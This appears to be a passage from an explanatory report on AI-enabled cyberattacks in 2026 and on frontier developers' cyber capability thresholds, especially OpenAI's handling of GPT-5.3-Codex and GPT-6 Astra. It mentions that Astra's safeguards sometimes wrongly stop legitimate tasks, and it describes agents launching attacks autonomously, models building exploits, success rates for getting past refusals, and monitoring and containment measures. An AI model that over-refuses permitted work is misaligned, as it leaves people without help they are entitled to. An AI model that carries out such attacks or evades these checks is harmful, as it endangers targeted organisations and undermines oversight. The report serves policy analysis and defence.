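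Other campaigns in 2026 needed much less ingenuity. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The firewalls' management pages were open to the internet and had weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. Amazon saw no use of a software flaw. It considered the attacker unsophisticated and says AI made the scale possible.

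The opposite happened in a campaign that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, traced to a Chinese-speaking attacker. The attacker used an agent running a DeepSeek model to look for targets, obtain exploits and start attacks without help. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that both autonomous attempts failed, because one target had an automatic login feature switched off and the other required users to log in. The only confirmed damage came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand.

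Unit 42 calls the margin of failure narrow because targets with weaker settings would have been susceptible. That's true of those two attacks, but how worrying it is depends on how common the weaker settings are. If one system in ten has them, an agent that can try hundreds of systems will soon find one, and the October campaign shows that such persistence takes little effort.

### From a breach to a loss

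The three large companies Reuters named described limited effects. Deere said it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed" and had fixed the problem. SharkNinja said the attack hit a separate site that held only product support information. The site Cummins was investigating belonged to an outside supplier. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took from any of the victims.

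Companies have a reason to play down a breach, and finding no sign of theft doesn't prove that none occurred. Still, their statements are plausible, because the agents counted as successful if they could run commands on a website, which may be well separated from the company's customer records or internal network. A hacker could therefore breach a well-known company without being able to reach anything valuable.

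A count of damage in October might also miss later losses. The hacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems, perhaps to steal money later. The exposed control panels created a further danger because they contained passwords and other secrets. A scan found that 11% of these secrets still worked, so anyone else who found the panels could have used them.

Other hackers have already used this kind of access to steal data. Another hacker Fagerland watched stole a large set of credit card data. In September, the Israeli security company Gambit Security documented a campaign in which AI agents helped breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* describes a Gambit case from the same month in which a hacker used Cairn against up to 100 companies over five days. These are probably the same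 campaign, and if so, about a quarter of the targets were breached. The September campaign had far fewer victims than the October one, but its losses are much clearer.

People still do important work in some of these attacks. In August, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* concludes from this case that the near-term threat is experienced criminals using agents to skip slow manual steps. The October hacker's short instructions suggest that some attacks now need less human involvement than that. Extortion may still need more, because someone has to work out which data matters and get the victim to pay.

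A general rise in attacks is poor evidence of what AI contributes. Європейська правда's *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026) reports that on 27 October, Norway's National Security Authority said successful cyber operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled in six months. The agency counted AI among the reasons for concern but had recorded no case of attackers using it in an operation in Norway. Victims often can't tell whether a person or an agent is behind an attack, so some of these operations may have involved AI. The tripling could equally have other causes, and the agency didn't name a particular attacker.

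## How developers' risk thresholds state these conditions

Developers have to choose safeguards before they know what attackers will do with a new model. Many use capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities a model might have, such as attacking a well-protected company without help. Developers promise to take certain precautions if they decide a model has crossed a threshold. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these promises commonly include halting development if a dangerous capability appears before suitable protections are ready.

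### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that make severe harm from misuse sufficiently unlikely. It also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A Critical model requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework doesn't specify the safeguards for Critical models, and it commits OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified them.

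OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out, so a designation may reflect caution rather than a demonstrated ability.

### What the definitions specify

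A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It might automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if it can either develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

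The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has compared its members' thresholds. The table takes its wording for Google, Anthropic and Meta from that comparison, as of May 2026.

| Threshold | Protection of the target | Human help | Network reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened" for whole attacks; not specified for finding and exploiting flaws | Little or none, since the model automates the work | Not specified |
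| OpenAI, Critical | "Hardened" | None, or only a high-level goal | Not specified, though the model may use tools |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Allowed, since the model may be helping a person | Not specified |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Not specified | Allowed, since the model may "enhance or automate" attacks | Not specified |
| Meta, first cyber threshold | Best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication | None | Not specified |

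Google's threshold requires a model to give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's threshold covers sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as chains of zero-day exploits and large intrusions that are hard to detect.

None of these definitions specifies whether the agent starts inside the network or whether anyone is monitoring it, though Anthropic's comes close on monitoring by mentioning detection. Meta has another threshold that partly accounts for defenders' response, covering models that can exploit critical zero-days before defenders find and patch them. OpenAI describes defences in slightly more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Its top cyber tier has the same definition as Critical, but the examples include adapting to hardened defences and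 sustaining an attack without human help.

The word "hardened" leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Forum found limited consensus on security best practice. AISI and Irregular seem to set different standards for what counts as hardened, so GPT-6 Astra could meet the second Critical condition by one standard but not the other.

In a post about preparing for models that reach its High threshold, OpenAI described them as models that can either develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that assists a skilled person could qualify under the second part, although the formal definition of High puts much more weight on automation.

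### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI still sold the model widely. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, these monitors sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Approved users could get more advanced help through a trusted-access programme. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. OpenAI later extended similar protections to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

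### The evidence that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

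The published evidence mostly concerns the first Critical condition, developing zero-day exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that benchmark uses known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public more recently. In that test, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days.

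Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits. Each exploit still depended on a condition that an attacker would have to arrange:

| Result | What the attacker would still need |
| --- | --- |
| Escaping the browser's sandbox and running commands on the computer | Someone whose browser opens the attacker's file |
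| Gaining full control of the operating system | An ordinary user's access to the machine |

Attackers often meet these conditions, for example by sending a deceptive link or using a stolen password. But the tests did not measure how often these methods would work, and OpenAI did not mention any defenders who might have noticed the attack.

The published results don't fully match the definition either. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, although a flaw in either could affect a huge number of machines. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, but experts led the tests and it is unclear how much they contributed. OpenAI may have withheld stronger evidence for security reasons. The designation seems reasonable as a precaution, but outsiders can't verify it from what OpenAI published. Astra's success on Zero Energy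 in December, after the designation, is better public evidence for the second condition because Astra took over a whole simulated company without a planted route.

### How OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could ask for defensive work such as secure code review, but that OpenAI blocked exploit creation.

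In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. But classifiers may still block the answer, OpenAI may act against the account after repeated attempts, and a single answer is rarely enough for an attack.

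Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A defender who can't get an exploit to test a fix may lose time while an attacker uses a different model.

OpenAI also restricted development. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

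### A new model under an old framework

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical two weeks later and does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

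OpenAI did change its practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the company's 29 September guidelines on training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI said then that it was working on a framework for its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also said that frontier models should have no live internet access during training. Unlike the threshold definitions, this rule directly limits network reach.

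These measures are more concrete than the 2025 standard, which required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticized that wording as too vague to show how much assurance would be enough. The criticism was about High models, but it applies at least as strongly to Critical ones, for which OpenAI had not yet written a standard.

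### Testing the model or the product

OpenAI's framework calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses and has the best available tools. OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra came from the configuration with Daybreak Blue access, so they roughly show the abilities of an approved user, or of an attacker who stole such a user's account, rather than those of an ordinary customer.

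To find out whether a product can be misused, a tester has to try to misuse it with its refusals, classifiers and account checks in place. The result can be very different from that of a test without these safeguards. For example, GPT-5.5's successes in ExploitGym disappeared when the filters were on and the prompts were ordinary. A developer needs both results to judge whether its safeguards are good enough to contain the model's abilities.

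The version without safeguards also matters because developers run it themselves. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the agents were running in an internal test without those safeguards. A threshold based only on the product sold to customers would not have covered that danger.

### When anyone can download a similar model

Restrictions on a closed model protect the public less once attackers can download a comparable model and run it without classifiers. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Astra, released in September, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. The gap could be longer if Astra was an unusually large advance, and AISI made its estimate before anyone outside OpenAI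 could test Astra.

Testing a model without safeguards then gives a forecast of what almost anyone will be able to do in about six months. Restricting the model still gives defenders that time to find flaws and install fixes, but the delay does little to protect machines that nobody patches.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition is weak when the other model is open-weight, because users can remove nearly any safeguard from it. That leaves the condition about overall risk as the main constraint, and OpenAI itself decides whether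 it has met it.

### Should thresholds measure capability or harm?

Capability thresholds are more practical because developers can test a model's abilities before release but can't yet observe the harm it will cause. The Forum found that capability was the most common basis for cyber thresholds. It considers risk thresholds a more direct measure, but hard to apply reliably because risk estimates are so uncertain.

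Estimates of expected loss can be very uncertain. Suppose a developer estimates that a model would cause $100 million in losses by multiplying five factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about 12 (3 to the power of √5), so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from $8 million to $1.2 billion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold for severe harm at more than $1 billion in losses or 50 deaths from a single incident. The range includes losses above and below that threshold, so a developer eager to release the model could choose inputs that keep the estimate below it.

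This is a good reason not to rely on a harm estimate alone, but capability thresholds don't avoid the problem. Whoever decides that an attack on a "reasonably hardened" target is dangerous enough to require safeguards has assumed something about how many such targets exist and how much harm a successful attack would do. These assumptions are harder to see than those in a harm estimate, and they can go out of date because the threshold's definition stays the same when companies patch faster or attackers get a similar model elsewhere.

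Estimating how much a new model raises the risk relative to an old one requires fewer uncertain inputs, because a developer can ignore any factor that the model doesn't change, such as the average loss per attack. In a similar approach at Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how far AI reduces the time, effort and knowledge each stage of an attack requires, and how much easier it makes attacking at scale. Reducing these requirements lets attackers try more targets, an effect that a score on a single hard exploit wouldn't capture.

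OpenAI has used both approaches. Its first framework, from 2023, allowed release only if a model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Its current framework starts from capability and then requires a judgement about the remaining harm. That order seems sensible because developers can take precautions early, once a model has demonstrated an ability, and then use an estimate of harm to help decide how strict those precautions should be and when to relax them.

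The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework's figure is far lower, but it applies to a single incident. If agents broke into 100,000 small companies and each company lost $20,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come close to that figure. Whether the campaign crossed the threshold would depend on whether OpenAI counted it as one incident or 100,000. The October 2026 hacker's campaign against more than 1,200 sites was an attack of this kind, and it required neither a Critical model nor hardened targets.
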